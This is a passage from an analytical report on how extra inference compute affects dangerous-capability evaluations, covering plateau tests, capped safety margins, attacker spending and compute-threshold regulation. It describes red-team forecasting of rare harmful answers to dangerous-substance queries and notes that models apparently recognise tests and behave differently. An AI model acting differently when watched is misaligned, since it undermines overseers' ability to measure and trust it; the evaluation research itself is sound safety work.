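Astra's failed attempts cost more than the budget limit suggests. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the attempts that ran out of budget actually cost $545–572 each. They don't count a third solution from that run, because it cost $405.

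Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or different software. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

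Astra solved two of these problems every time and failed on 56 others in all 172 completed attempts, two to five per problem. The results resemble the earlier example of a benchmark that mixes problems with very different success rates. Adamczewski and Bloom's reading of the additional attempts, that spending more finds more solutions, holds for problems 1, 548 and 571, which Astra solved only some of the time and at a cost above $300. On the rest, the extra spending produced no solutions.

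Those failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve any particular problem, since even with a one-in-three chance of success it would fail three times in a row 30% of the time. The failures on all 56 problems together are stronger evidence that its success rate is low. If every problem had the same success rate, a rate above about 1.7% would have produced at least one success with 95% probability. At a rate of 1% and the average of roughly $1,100 per attempt across all of these runs, one solution would cost about $110,000. That is too much for most evaluators but well within the budget of a state or a large company.

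The Lean requirement may also have hidden some of Astra's ability. Epoch AI describes an earlier AI solution to a different Erdős problem. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model might find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems and still use up its budget while writing it in Lean.

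By 29 October 2026, the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Astra had failed at least 12 of the 17 in Epoch AI's tests, at least five of them in two or more completed attempts. Epoch AI's list doesn't include the compute used for the new solutions, so they could reflect better training, far more inference or both.

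## Telling a limit of the model from a limit of the test

Astra's failures on the Erdős problems could reflect a lack of ideas or the effort of writing proofs in Lean. Similarly, a curve may be flat because the model has reached its limit or because a rule of the test kept it from using the extra compute.

### Rules that flatten a curve

A token budget is rarely the only limit on a run. Evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro usually stop an agent after 50 to 250 turns, where a turn is one model reply and any tool use that goes with it. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens. If the cap stays at 50 turns, raising the token budget from 1 million to 30 million will change almost nothing, however capable the model is. TerminalBench instead limits the time per task, with a median limit of 15 minutes, so the score also depends on how fast the model runs.

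Readers often can't tell whether a turn cap or time limit affected a published result. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 57 didn't mention a turn cap and 47 didn't mention a time limit.

The study had large token budgets but kept some other limits fixed. A model could reason for at most 16,000 tokens per reply. On FrontierMath, it had to submit a program that returned the answer within 30 seconds, so a correct method that needed a minute of calculation counted as a failure. The summaries that replace old text in long runs can also lose a detail that the model needs later.

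A plateau can also occur because the grader doesn't tell the model whether each answer is correct. Without this feedback, five of the six models levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam before the 5-million-token limit. Claude Opus 4 was one of the five, but with feedback it was still improving at the limit.

### Out of ideas, or stopped too soon?

McFadyen and colleagues ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row, which may also have stopped some models too soon. On most benchmarks, using a tool between answers restarted the count, but on FrontierMath it didn't. When models received no feedback, this rule ended 94% of runs on FrontierMath, 100% on HealthBench and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro.

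The paper describes these runs as unsolved, but runs without feedback continued after a correct answer, so the percentages include runs in which the model was repeating a correct answer. After each submission, a prompt invited the model to refine its answer or try a different approach, but a model with high confidence in its answer has little reason to do either. Repetition without feedback is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't find another approach.

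Runs with feedback are more informative, because the model repeated itself after the grader had rejected its answer. On FrontierMath, 35% of these runs failed, and the guard ended about 86% of the failures. On SWE-Bench Pro, the guard ended 99% of the failures. The model was probably stuck in the runs that the guard ended, though a fresh start without the rejected answers in its context might still have helped.

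On Humanity's Last Exam, the guard ended 98% of runs without feedback, but splitting the budget among ten separate runs raised the score by 19 percentage points. The single runs had therefore stopped while the models could still produce correct answers. On FrontierMath, ten separate runs added less than 3 points. That is closer to what one would expect if the models had reached their limit, though each run had only a tenth of the budget. Switching off the guard for a sample of runs would test this directly.

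HealthBench gained 28 points from fresh starts, but its grader is much less reliable. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out because it scores answers too high about as often as too low. That works for an average, but this comparison counts a task as solved if any of ten runs passes, so one grade that is too high can be enough. Suppose an answer deserves a score of 0.20, the pass mark is 0.38 and the grading errors have a standard deviation of 0.24. One such answer would pass 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time if the errors were independent. In practice the errors tend to recur on the same questions, so the true effect is smaller. The problem hardly affects Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check.

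### A score that can't fall

The curves in the same study credit each run with its best answer so far. If s is the highest score that a run ever reaches, and κ is the number of tokens it has used when it first gets there, then the run's score at budget t is

S(t) = s if t ≥ κ, and 0 otherwise

A curve built this way can level off but never fall, even if the model later abandons every correct answer it found.

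Suppose a model has correct answers to 50 of 100 tasks after 1 million tokens. By 10 million, it has solved 10 more but replaced 12 of its correct answers with wrong ones. Its best-so-far score rises from 50% to 60%, but only 48% of its current answers are correct. Li and colleagues ran agents separately at each budget and scored the results, so their curves could fall, and some did. Part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from how they scored answers.

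The best-so-far score suits an attacker who can see that an exploit worked and keep it. A user who can't check answers will do worse. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, however, a language model that chose among the submitted answers made up much of the difference on some benchmarks.

### What a run of failures rules out

Sometimes the score is flat because the model has failed every attempt at the remaining problems. If it fails n independent attempts at one problem, the 95% upper bound on p, its chance of success per attempt, is the value at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

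(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 100 failures, the upper bound on p is about 3%. If p were 3%, 100 further attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time. The true p may be far lower, but 100 failures are too few to establish that.

The table gives the bound for different numbers of failures. If p were at the bound, a user could make the number of attempts in the last column and still have less than a 5% chance of success.

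| Failures in a row | Upper bound on p | User's attempts with less than a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0 |
| 100 | 3% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 171 |

To meet this standard, the evaluator needs nearly 60 times as many attempts as the user. Ruling out success within 1,000 attempts, for example, would take about 58,000 failures on the same problem. An evaluator with a smaller budget than the user therefore can't get that assurance from counting failures alone.

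Pooling failures across problems gives a tighter bound, but assumes that p is the same for all of them. The earlier figure of 1.7% for Astra's 172 failures on 56 Erdős problems depends on this assumption. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average pass rate doesn't show how success varies between tasks, and that running each task only a few times adds noise. With five runs per task, a model will fail all five on about a third of the tasks where p is 20%. Evaluators should therefore rerun the tasks a model never solved before concluding that it can't solve them.

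### Testing whether a curve has flattened

Li and colleagues propose a statistical test for the plateau itself. They calculate each task's gain from one budget to the next. With one run per task, the gain is +1 if the agent newly solves the task, −1 if it no longer solves it, and 0 otherwise. They average the gains and calculate a lower confidence bound:

C = average gain − 1.645 × standard error

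They estimate the standard error by resampling the gains 10,000 times, then reduce it slightly because the tasks come from a benchmark of limited size. They count the step as a real improvement if C is above zero. The plateau starts at the budget reached by the last such step.

In the worked example, Qwen3-235B attempts 189 search tasks at budgets from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, in steps of 16,000. The first three steps count as improvements. At the last step, from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens, C is −4.5 percentage points, which puts the plateau at 112,000.

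A negative C means the test didn't detect a gain, but there may still have been one. Suppose one task in five changes between solved and unsolved at the last step. The standard error is then about 3.1 points, and only an observed gain above 5.1 points would count as detected. The test would miss a true gain of 5 points about half the time.

The step is also very short, adding only 14% more tokens. A 5-point gain over that step equals a slope of more than 85 points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues' cut-off for a flat curve was 1 point, so "plateau" means very different things in the two studies. Qwen3-235B may well have slowed down, since its gains at the earlier steps were large enough to detect, but it could have kept improving at a much slower rate without the change being detected.

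An evaluator who wants to claim that a model has stopped improving needs the upper bound instead, which is the average gain plus 1.645 standard errors. With the assumed standard error, the observed gain at the last step would be about 0.6 points and the upper bound 5.7, so the data would be consistent with either no gain or a substantial one.

Li and colleagues recommend a stricter test when there are several steps, so that one lucky result doesn't count as an improvement. For five steps, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.326. The stricter test also makes real gains harder to detect and a false plateau more likely. Running each task more times is a better remedy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used ten runs on each of 500 tasks, which reduces the error from run-to-run luck by a factor of about three compared with a single run.

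### Changing the test

Better statistics can show whether a curve is flat, but not why. To find that out, an evaluator has to change part of the test and run it again.

The simplest change is to raise the budget tenfold. On FrontierMath, this raised the score by about 12 points, so the usual budget had understated the models' ability. If the score doesn't change, the evaluator should check how the runs ended and, if the model stopped early, try splitting the budget among fresh runs.

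Supplying a missing fact or a hint can show which part of a problem is too hard. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy where longer reasoning had not, so the model had lacked information. Starting an agent partway through a task is a similar check for missing skills. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a 2024 study by Phuong and colleagues, who divided a task called "Implement paper" into four stages and started agents ten times at the beginning of each. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all forty attempts, so help with any one stage would probably not have been enough for either model.

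From those failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Forty failures at the whole task would give a bound of only about 1 in 14. The tighter bound assumes that an agent has to pass through the same four stages and start each from a point like the one the researchers prepared. An agent working by itself might reach different starting points. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also cites Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates built from stages can understate success on the whole task.

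Li and colleagues tried improving the scaffold, the software around the model. In one version, the agent summarised its progress before each turn. In another, GPT-5 checked the work and the agent revised it. They tested both versions with Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding and tool-use tasks. GPT-5's feedback raised the scores, especially on coding, but the curves still flattened or fell.

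The paper concludes that the plateau is an inherent limit of making one run longer. Two models and two alternative scaffolds are too few to support this, and the tests left out newer methods that compress the history. The feedback also raised the level at which the curves flattened, so users could get better results from these models than the original plateau, though some of the gain came from GPT-5's ability.

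Fine-tuning can bring out ability that prompting misses, as it did when Snell and colleagues trained their model to revise its answers. If a little training on easy examples raises the score a lot, the model probably had most of the skill already. After longer training it is harder to tell, because the training may have taught the skill. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that when evaluators optimise for a rare behaviour, the search can find cases too rare to matter in practice, or miss real ones because it changes the wrong thing.

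Running a stronger model under the same rules checks whether the test leaves room for higher scores. McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment included six models. The rank correlations they report imply that, at the largest budget, the newer model scored higher in 14 of the 15 possible pairs on FrontierMath, but in only eight on HealthBench. An older model's plateau on FrontierMath is therefore at least partly a limit of that model. On HealthBench, old and new models level off at similar scores, so the comparison can't show whether the limit comes from the models or from the test.

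### Forecasting successes too rare to see

Even after these checks, the evaluator may have only failures to work with. Erik Jones (not the author of the Hex study) and colleagues found a way to measure success rates far below 3/n. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a given text gives the chance that the model will write that text, even if the chance is one in a billion.

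Researchers generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each query, they calculated the chance that a Claude model would give a specified harmful answer. Their forecast focuses on the few queries most likely to produce that answer, because an attacker who tries many queries benefits most from those.

Let Q(n) be the success probability that only one query in n reaches. Under assumptions from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten best queries in a small sample and extrapolate to larger n. For example, suppose one query in 100 reaches a success probability of 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase in n shrinks what remains by a third. One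 query in 10,000 should then reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

When the forecasting method used 900 queries to predict the highest success rate among 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, it did so 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. It tended to overestimate slightly, and by more as the forecasts reached further.

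Most of these results are for one exact answer. Its probability is only a lower bound on p, because a harmful request or a hard problem usually has many answers that would count as a success. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the best query's success rate would pass 50%. This version is closer to real use, but it can't forecast from a sample with no successes.

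*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst case among new queries. If a share q of all queries has a success rate above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. But q is hard to estimate when no query in the sample comes close to the threshold.

Both methods assume the new queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to a thousand times beyond the sample, but only for attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each failure will soon try queries unlike any in the sample.

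## How a ceiling limits the margin

Under the constant-gain rule, the safety margin grows as long as the attacker's budget grows. If extra inference can replace only a limited amount of training, the margin should stop growing at that limit.

### Adding a cap to the rule

The capped rule below is this report's own arithmetic, not a published method. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated exchange rates and spans but didn't use them to calculate a safety margin.

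Let *r* be the exchange rate, in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute per OOM of inference compute. Let *S* be the span, the most training compute that inference can replace. The evaluator has already used *a* OOMs of inference beyond a single attempt, and an attacker could add another *b* OOMs. For example, an evaluator who makes ten attempts at each task has *a* = 1.

The evaluator's result already includes a gain worth ra OOMs of training. The attacker uses a + b OOMs in all, which without a limit would be worth r(a + b). With a limit, the total can't exceed S. Subtracting the part that the evaluator has already measured gives

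margin = the smaller of rb and S − ra

If ra is as large as S, the margin is zero, because the evaluator has already measured everything that the method can add.

The table shows a worked example with a = 1 and b = 4, where the evaluator makes 10 attempts per task and the attacker makes 100,000. The rates and spans are Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 figures for repeated sampling. They come from one old programming system, so they illustrate the rule but are no basis for setting a current model's margin.

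| | Answers hard to check | Answers easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, r | 1/1.45, or 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Span, S | 1 OOM | 3 OOMs |
| Gain already measured, ra | 0.7 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs |
| Uncapped margin, rb | 2.8 OOMs (a factor of about 570) | 2 OOMs (a factor of 100) |
| Room left, S − ra | 0.3 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs |
| Capped margin | 0.3 OOMs (a factor of about 2) | 2 OOMs (a factor of 100) |

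Without the cap, the task that is harder to check gets the larger margin. The easier task should get it, since 100,000 attempts help most when someone can recognise a success. The uncapped rule gets this backwards because it applies the rate of 0.69 to four more OOMs of inference, although the estimate covers only 1.45 OOMs in total and the evaluator has already used one OOM.

Suppose a developer trained the model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the evaluator thinks that a model trained with ten times as much compute would be dangerous on either task. Under the capped rule, the model passes on the hard-to-check task, where it could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It fails on the easy-to-check task, where it could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the uncapped rule, it fails on both.

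### What changes the margin

The cap starts to matter when b exceeds S/r − a. On the hard-to-check task, this threshold is 0.45 OOMs, so attacker spending beyond 2.8 times the evaluator's budget makes no difference. On the easy-to-check task, it is 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times the evaluator's budget, which happens to match the gap between the budgets of a typical safety evaluation and a determined state in Noam Brown's round numbers.

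If the attacker's total budget stays the same, each tenfold increase in the evaluator's testing budget reduces the margin by r until it reaches zero. On the hard-to-check task, 28 attempts instead of 10 would eliminate the margin. On the easy-to-check task, 100 attempts instead of 10 would only reduce it from 2 OOMs (a factor of 100) to 1.5 (a factor of 32). There the evaluator can't match an attacker with a much larger budget and has to rely on the estimate.

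When the cap applies, an error in S changes the margin by the same amount. If the true span on the hard-to-check task were 2 OOMs, the margin would be 1.3 OOMs instead of 0.3, a factor of 20 instead of 2. The cautious assumption about r is easier to get backwards, because it reverses at the cap. Below the cap, a cautious evaluator should assume a high r, because the attacker then gains more from each OOM. At the cap, the evaluator should assume a low r, because a high r implies that testing has already used up most of the span. With r = 0.5, the hard-to-check margin would be 0.5 OOMs instead of 0.3.

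The sudden stop at S is a simplification, because small gains may continue beyond it. Villalobos and Atkinson end the span where saving one more OOM of training would take six OOMs of inference. In the example, the attacker goes 3.55 OOMs past the end of the hard-to-check span. If each of those OOMs saved at most one-sixth of an OOM of training, together they would add at most 0.6 OOMs. That would bring the margin to 0.9 OOMs, or a factor of 8, which is still far below 570.

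### A separate cap for each task and method

Villalobos and Atkinson expected the span to depend on the task. They thought 1 or 2 OOMs of inference compute could replace about 1 OOM of training compute on most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts. On tasks that need a chain of reasoning or split into easier parts, they thought 2 or 3 OOMs could replace about 2. With S = 2 and r = 0.8, the example gives a margin of 1.2 OOMs, or a factor of 16. If the task is to recall an arbitrary fact that training left out, and the model has no search tool, the span and the margin are both about zero.

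The cap can vary a lot even within one field. Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that success at hacking may be easy to verify, because hacking can involve reaching a concrete goal in a formal system. That describes an attacker who looks for a flaw in a program and tries each exploit on a private copy, where failures have no consequences. Breaking into a live company network is different, because one failed attempt can alert the defenders. A single cap for "cyber" would be too low for the first attacker or too high for the second.

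The cap also depends on the method. If an evaluator finds a plateau with majority voting, an attacker with a good verifier may get well past it. Attackers can also combine methods, which Villalobos and Atkinson thought might replace 2 or 3 OOMs of training compute. With that span and the same r, the hard-to-check margin would be between 1.3 and 2.3 OOMs, or a factor of 20 to 200.

Averaging over tasks can hide the dangerous ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory textbook, warns that a model whose average performance improves smoothly can still fail catastrophically in rare cases that matter for safety. The same applies to margins. Suppose a test suite has 90 hard-to-check tasks and 10 easy-to-check ones, with the capped margins from the table. The average margin is 0.48 OOMs, a factor of 3, but the attacker gains a factor of 100 on the ten easy-to-check tasks,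 and that is the margin that matters if the attacker needs only one of those ten to work.

AISI's cyber results show how this can happen with real tasks. An evaluator who assumed a ceiling at 10 million tokens because most tasks gained nothing from more would have missed the roughly 8% of tasks that agents solved only with larger budgets.

### Ord and the reply from plateaus

Toby Ord worries that enough inference could make a model below a legal training threshold perform like one above it. In the GovAI report, he expects the threat to appear first on a small number of important tasks, where someone might use 100,000 times more inference than usual.

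He applies the same reasoning to stolen models. Stealing a model is less attractive to someone who wants to serve millions of users, because they would still have to pay for all the inference. But a thief who wants help with only a few tasks, such as getting hold of a biological weapon, can spend a lot on each, so more models become good enough for that purpose.

Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate is almost the same as Ord's, so his reply depends on the plateaus he found. At that rate and without a plateau, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference would perform like one trained with about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the 10²⁷ in Ord's example.

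With the caps from the table and no earlier testing (a = 0), Ord's model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP on hard-to-check tasks and 10²⁶ on easy-to-check ones. The cap makes the jump between 6 and 60 times smaller than under Ord's 0.7 rule, but the smaller jump still takes the model to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla says only that his findings "slightly undermine" Ord's worry.

He also has the least evidence for plateaus in the cases where the span is likely to be longest. His data cover single benchmark runs, and he leaves repeated sampling for later work. He found that the number of tokens at which models reach their best score has generally grown over time, so a ceiling measured on this year's models may be too low for next year's.

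Ord's evidence that companies are pushing plateaus back also has a weakness, because it comes from models that were trained differently. He points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. In the chart in Forethought's version of the paper, o3 scores 76% to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, while o1-mini and another early model, o1-preview, score between about 8% and 13%. Most of the increase is therefore between models, and the chart can't show how much of it came from inference alone.

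The size of the span affects where regulators would need to set the limit on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla did his analysis for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and oversee those above 10²². To ensure that no legal model, however much inference compute it uses, can outperform a single attempt by a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, regulators would have to lower the limit to 10²³ if the span is 1 OOM. If the span is 3 OOMs, they would have to lower it to 10²¹, below the level where MIRI's proposed oversight begins.

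Although their papers' titles suggest more disagreement, Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both accept that plateaus exist, and both would keep training-compute thresholds but adjust them for inference. Ord notes that models with a lot of training compute also benefit from inference. He suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. He also suggests judging models by tests that assume a large inference budget, but regulators would still have to decide how large that budget should be and what to assume about larger ones.

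The capped rule does not cover Ord's other concern. A developer can run a model with a large inference budget, train a new model to give equally good answers without the extra inference, and repeat the process. The new model may then have its own span, so the cap measured on the old model no longer applies.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, starting from random play. Ord estimates that it went through about 1,160 rounds. At the end, its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, so it played at a professional level even without search. Ord wrote in 2025 that AI companies hadn't yet visibly succeeded with this method on language models, and Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence since then circumstantial. The extra work counts as training compute, so it may push a model over a legal threshold. An evaluator who had tested only the original model would have to test the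 improved one from scratch.

### Estimating what an attacker would spend

The rule also needs a value for b, which depends on the attacker. Tommaso Cerruti (2026), in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, argues that evaluators should include inference compute in their threat model. An attacker can write many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and put more compute into whatever looks promising. This makes economic sense whenever the expected payoff exceeds the cost.

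For example, suppose a successful break-in is worth $1 million to a criminal group. If more inference would raise its chance of success from 20% to 30%, the group should be willing to pay up to $100,000 for the extra inference, which is 4 OOMs more than a $10 test run. If the curve flattens at 20%, the group has no reason to spend more. Payoffs therefore give a rough upper limit for b when the attacker wants money, but they are much less useful when the attacker is a state with political or military motives.

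Cerruti wants evaluators to report the risk at several levels of attacker effort and to state the conditions under which each safety claim holds. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown similarly proposes evaluating models with curves of performance against compute, and wants developers to update their preparedness frameworks for realistic high-compute use. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend such curves, and ask evaluators to report the other rules of the test, since those rules may be why a curve is flat. A curve clearly improves on a single score, but it ends at the evaluator's largest budget, so the reader still has to assume something about S beyond that point.

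Tillman is more pessimistic about finding a stable value for S. He thinks compute extrapolation, where a model keeps improving beyond the budgets it used in training, makes tests of dangerous capabilities much harder. He suggests gains might continue up to a thousand or a million times those budgets, which is another 3 to 6 OOMs of inference. At a rate of 0.5, they would replace 1.5 to 3 OOMs of training. This is probably an upper estimate for that much inference, because he expects gains to slow as models go further beyond their training budgets. He presents the range as a belief and gives no measurements of where any particular model stops improving.

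*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that there is still no general theory of when extra inference gives a model new information and when it only repeats the same noise. It recommends asking what changed when performance improved. A higher score might come from more varied attempts, deeper reasoning or a better verifier, and these have different limits. If it came from a better verifier, the evaluator should expect an attacker with a better or worse verifier to reach a different ceiling.

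### The cost of a wrong cap

If the cap is too low, a dangerous model passes. The evaluator measures S with the methods available at the time, but an attacker may use the model much later, with better methods. Li and colleagues raised the level at which their agents plateaued just by having GPT-5 comment on the work. Fine-tuning can also be cheap. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes how an adversary could improve a hacking agent with about $36 of compute.

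Human help can matter more than extra inference or training compute. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 5% of the time, so it completes the whole attack about 4% of the time. If more inference makes the first two steps certain but the third has reached its ceiling, the model working alone still succeeds only 5% of the time. With the same extra inference, a group whose expert gets the third step right nine times in ten would succeed 90% of the time. A ceiling on one step therefore protects mainly against attackers who lack the skill for that step.

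The allowance for later improvements depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict it when someone finds a better scaffold. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the cap for an open-weight model has to allow for methods nobody has invented yet.

A cap that is too high also has drawbacks. The capped and uncapped margins on the hard-to-check task differ by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, more than a GPT generation. A developer who used the larger margin unnecessarily might withhold an ordinary model from people who would use it to find and fix security flaws. If the margin is wide enough, every new model fails, and the test no longer shows which models are dangerous.

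How far to err on the side of caution depends on the relative size of these costs. Suppose each OOM by which the margin is too small costs L, and each OOM by which it is too large costs H. The margin with the lowest expected cost is the smallest one whose chance of being too small is no more than

H / (H + L)

If being an order of magnitude short is 19 times as bad as being an order of magnitude over, the evaluator should accept at most a 5% chance that the margin is too small.

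Now suppose the evaluator assigns a 70% probability to S being 1 OOM on the hard-to-check task, 20% to 2 OOMs and 10% to 3 OOMs. The table shows the consequences, again with a = 1 and b = 4.

| Margin | Equivalent increase in training compute | Chance that it is too small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 OOMs | about 2 times | 30% |
| 1.3 OOMs | about 20 times | 10% |
| 2.3 OOMs | about 200 times | 0% |

Only the largest of these margins meets the 5% standard, even though the evaluator thinks the smallest is probably enough. The largest margin is much closer to the uncapped factor of 570 than to the factor of 2 that the most likely span would give. To use a smaller margin, the evaluator needs evidence that rules out the longer spans, which means changing the test to check that a plateau is real. AISI says the plateaus in its own early cyber results could shift with larger samples.

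### What developers and regulators ask for

Developers already vary inference in some safety tests. Future of Life Institute's comparison of models from 2025 records flexible token limits in cyber evaluations, and results for five attempts per question in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Five attempts use 0.7 OOMs more inference than one. With the figures from the worked example, that would use up about half of the hard-to-check span but only 12% of the easy-to-check one.

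OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework treats the result of any one-time effort to bring out a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound. That fits the evidence from larger budgets, but a lower bound doesn't establish how large the margin should be. The framework also divides testing into cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". A Deep Dive with a very large budget could provide an estimate of S, which the Scalable Evaluations could then use until the model or its scaffold changed.

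OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, depends on legal thresholds for training compute, while its Preparedness Framework doesn't. A model that falls below a legal threshold but becomes dangerous with enough inference could therefore still come under the Preparedness Framework.

Developers can also build in a margin by testing for an easier skill that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if extra inference can't make up the difference in training compute between the two skills. If the easier skill appears with 1 order of magnitude (OOM) less training compute, that difference is enough for a margin of 0.3 OOMs but not for a margin of 2 OOMs.

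Outside testers can't always choose how much inference to use. Axios reports that they often share a single access point with a usage limit, which keeps them from running large evaluations before release. In the formula, *a* stays small even if the tester has money to spend, and the developer could raise it by lifting the limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently in tests, the measured capability may be wrong, and an allowance for inference won't correct that error.

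*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, includes a principle of contextual risk assessment. Signatories recognise that they should consider the software around a model and the computing resources available at inference, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The principle sets no token budget, exchange rate or ceiling, so a developer who also has to match the capabilities of likely misusers must choose a value for b and defend it.

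A developer could claim a ceiling in a form that others can check. It might say that it tested a named agent on a set of hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, that the agent could verify its own exploits, and that it assumes further inference would add the equivalent of no more than 2 OOMs of training compute. Regulators could then question each number separately and ask for a new test when a better agent came out.

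The safety chapter is relevant only to the most advanced models, those with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code. The AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord notes that the EU's AI Office can also designate a model because of its capabilities, but somebody first has to notice them. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below this threshold. With a margin of 0.3 OOMs, it could perform like a model trained at the threshold, and with a margin of 2 OOMs, like one trained with 50 times the threshold.
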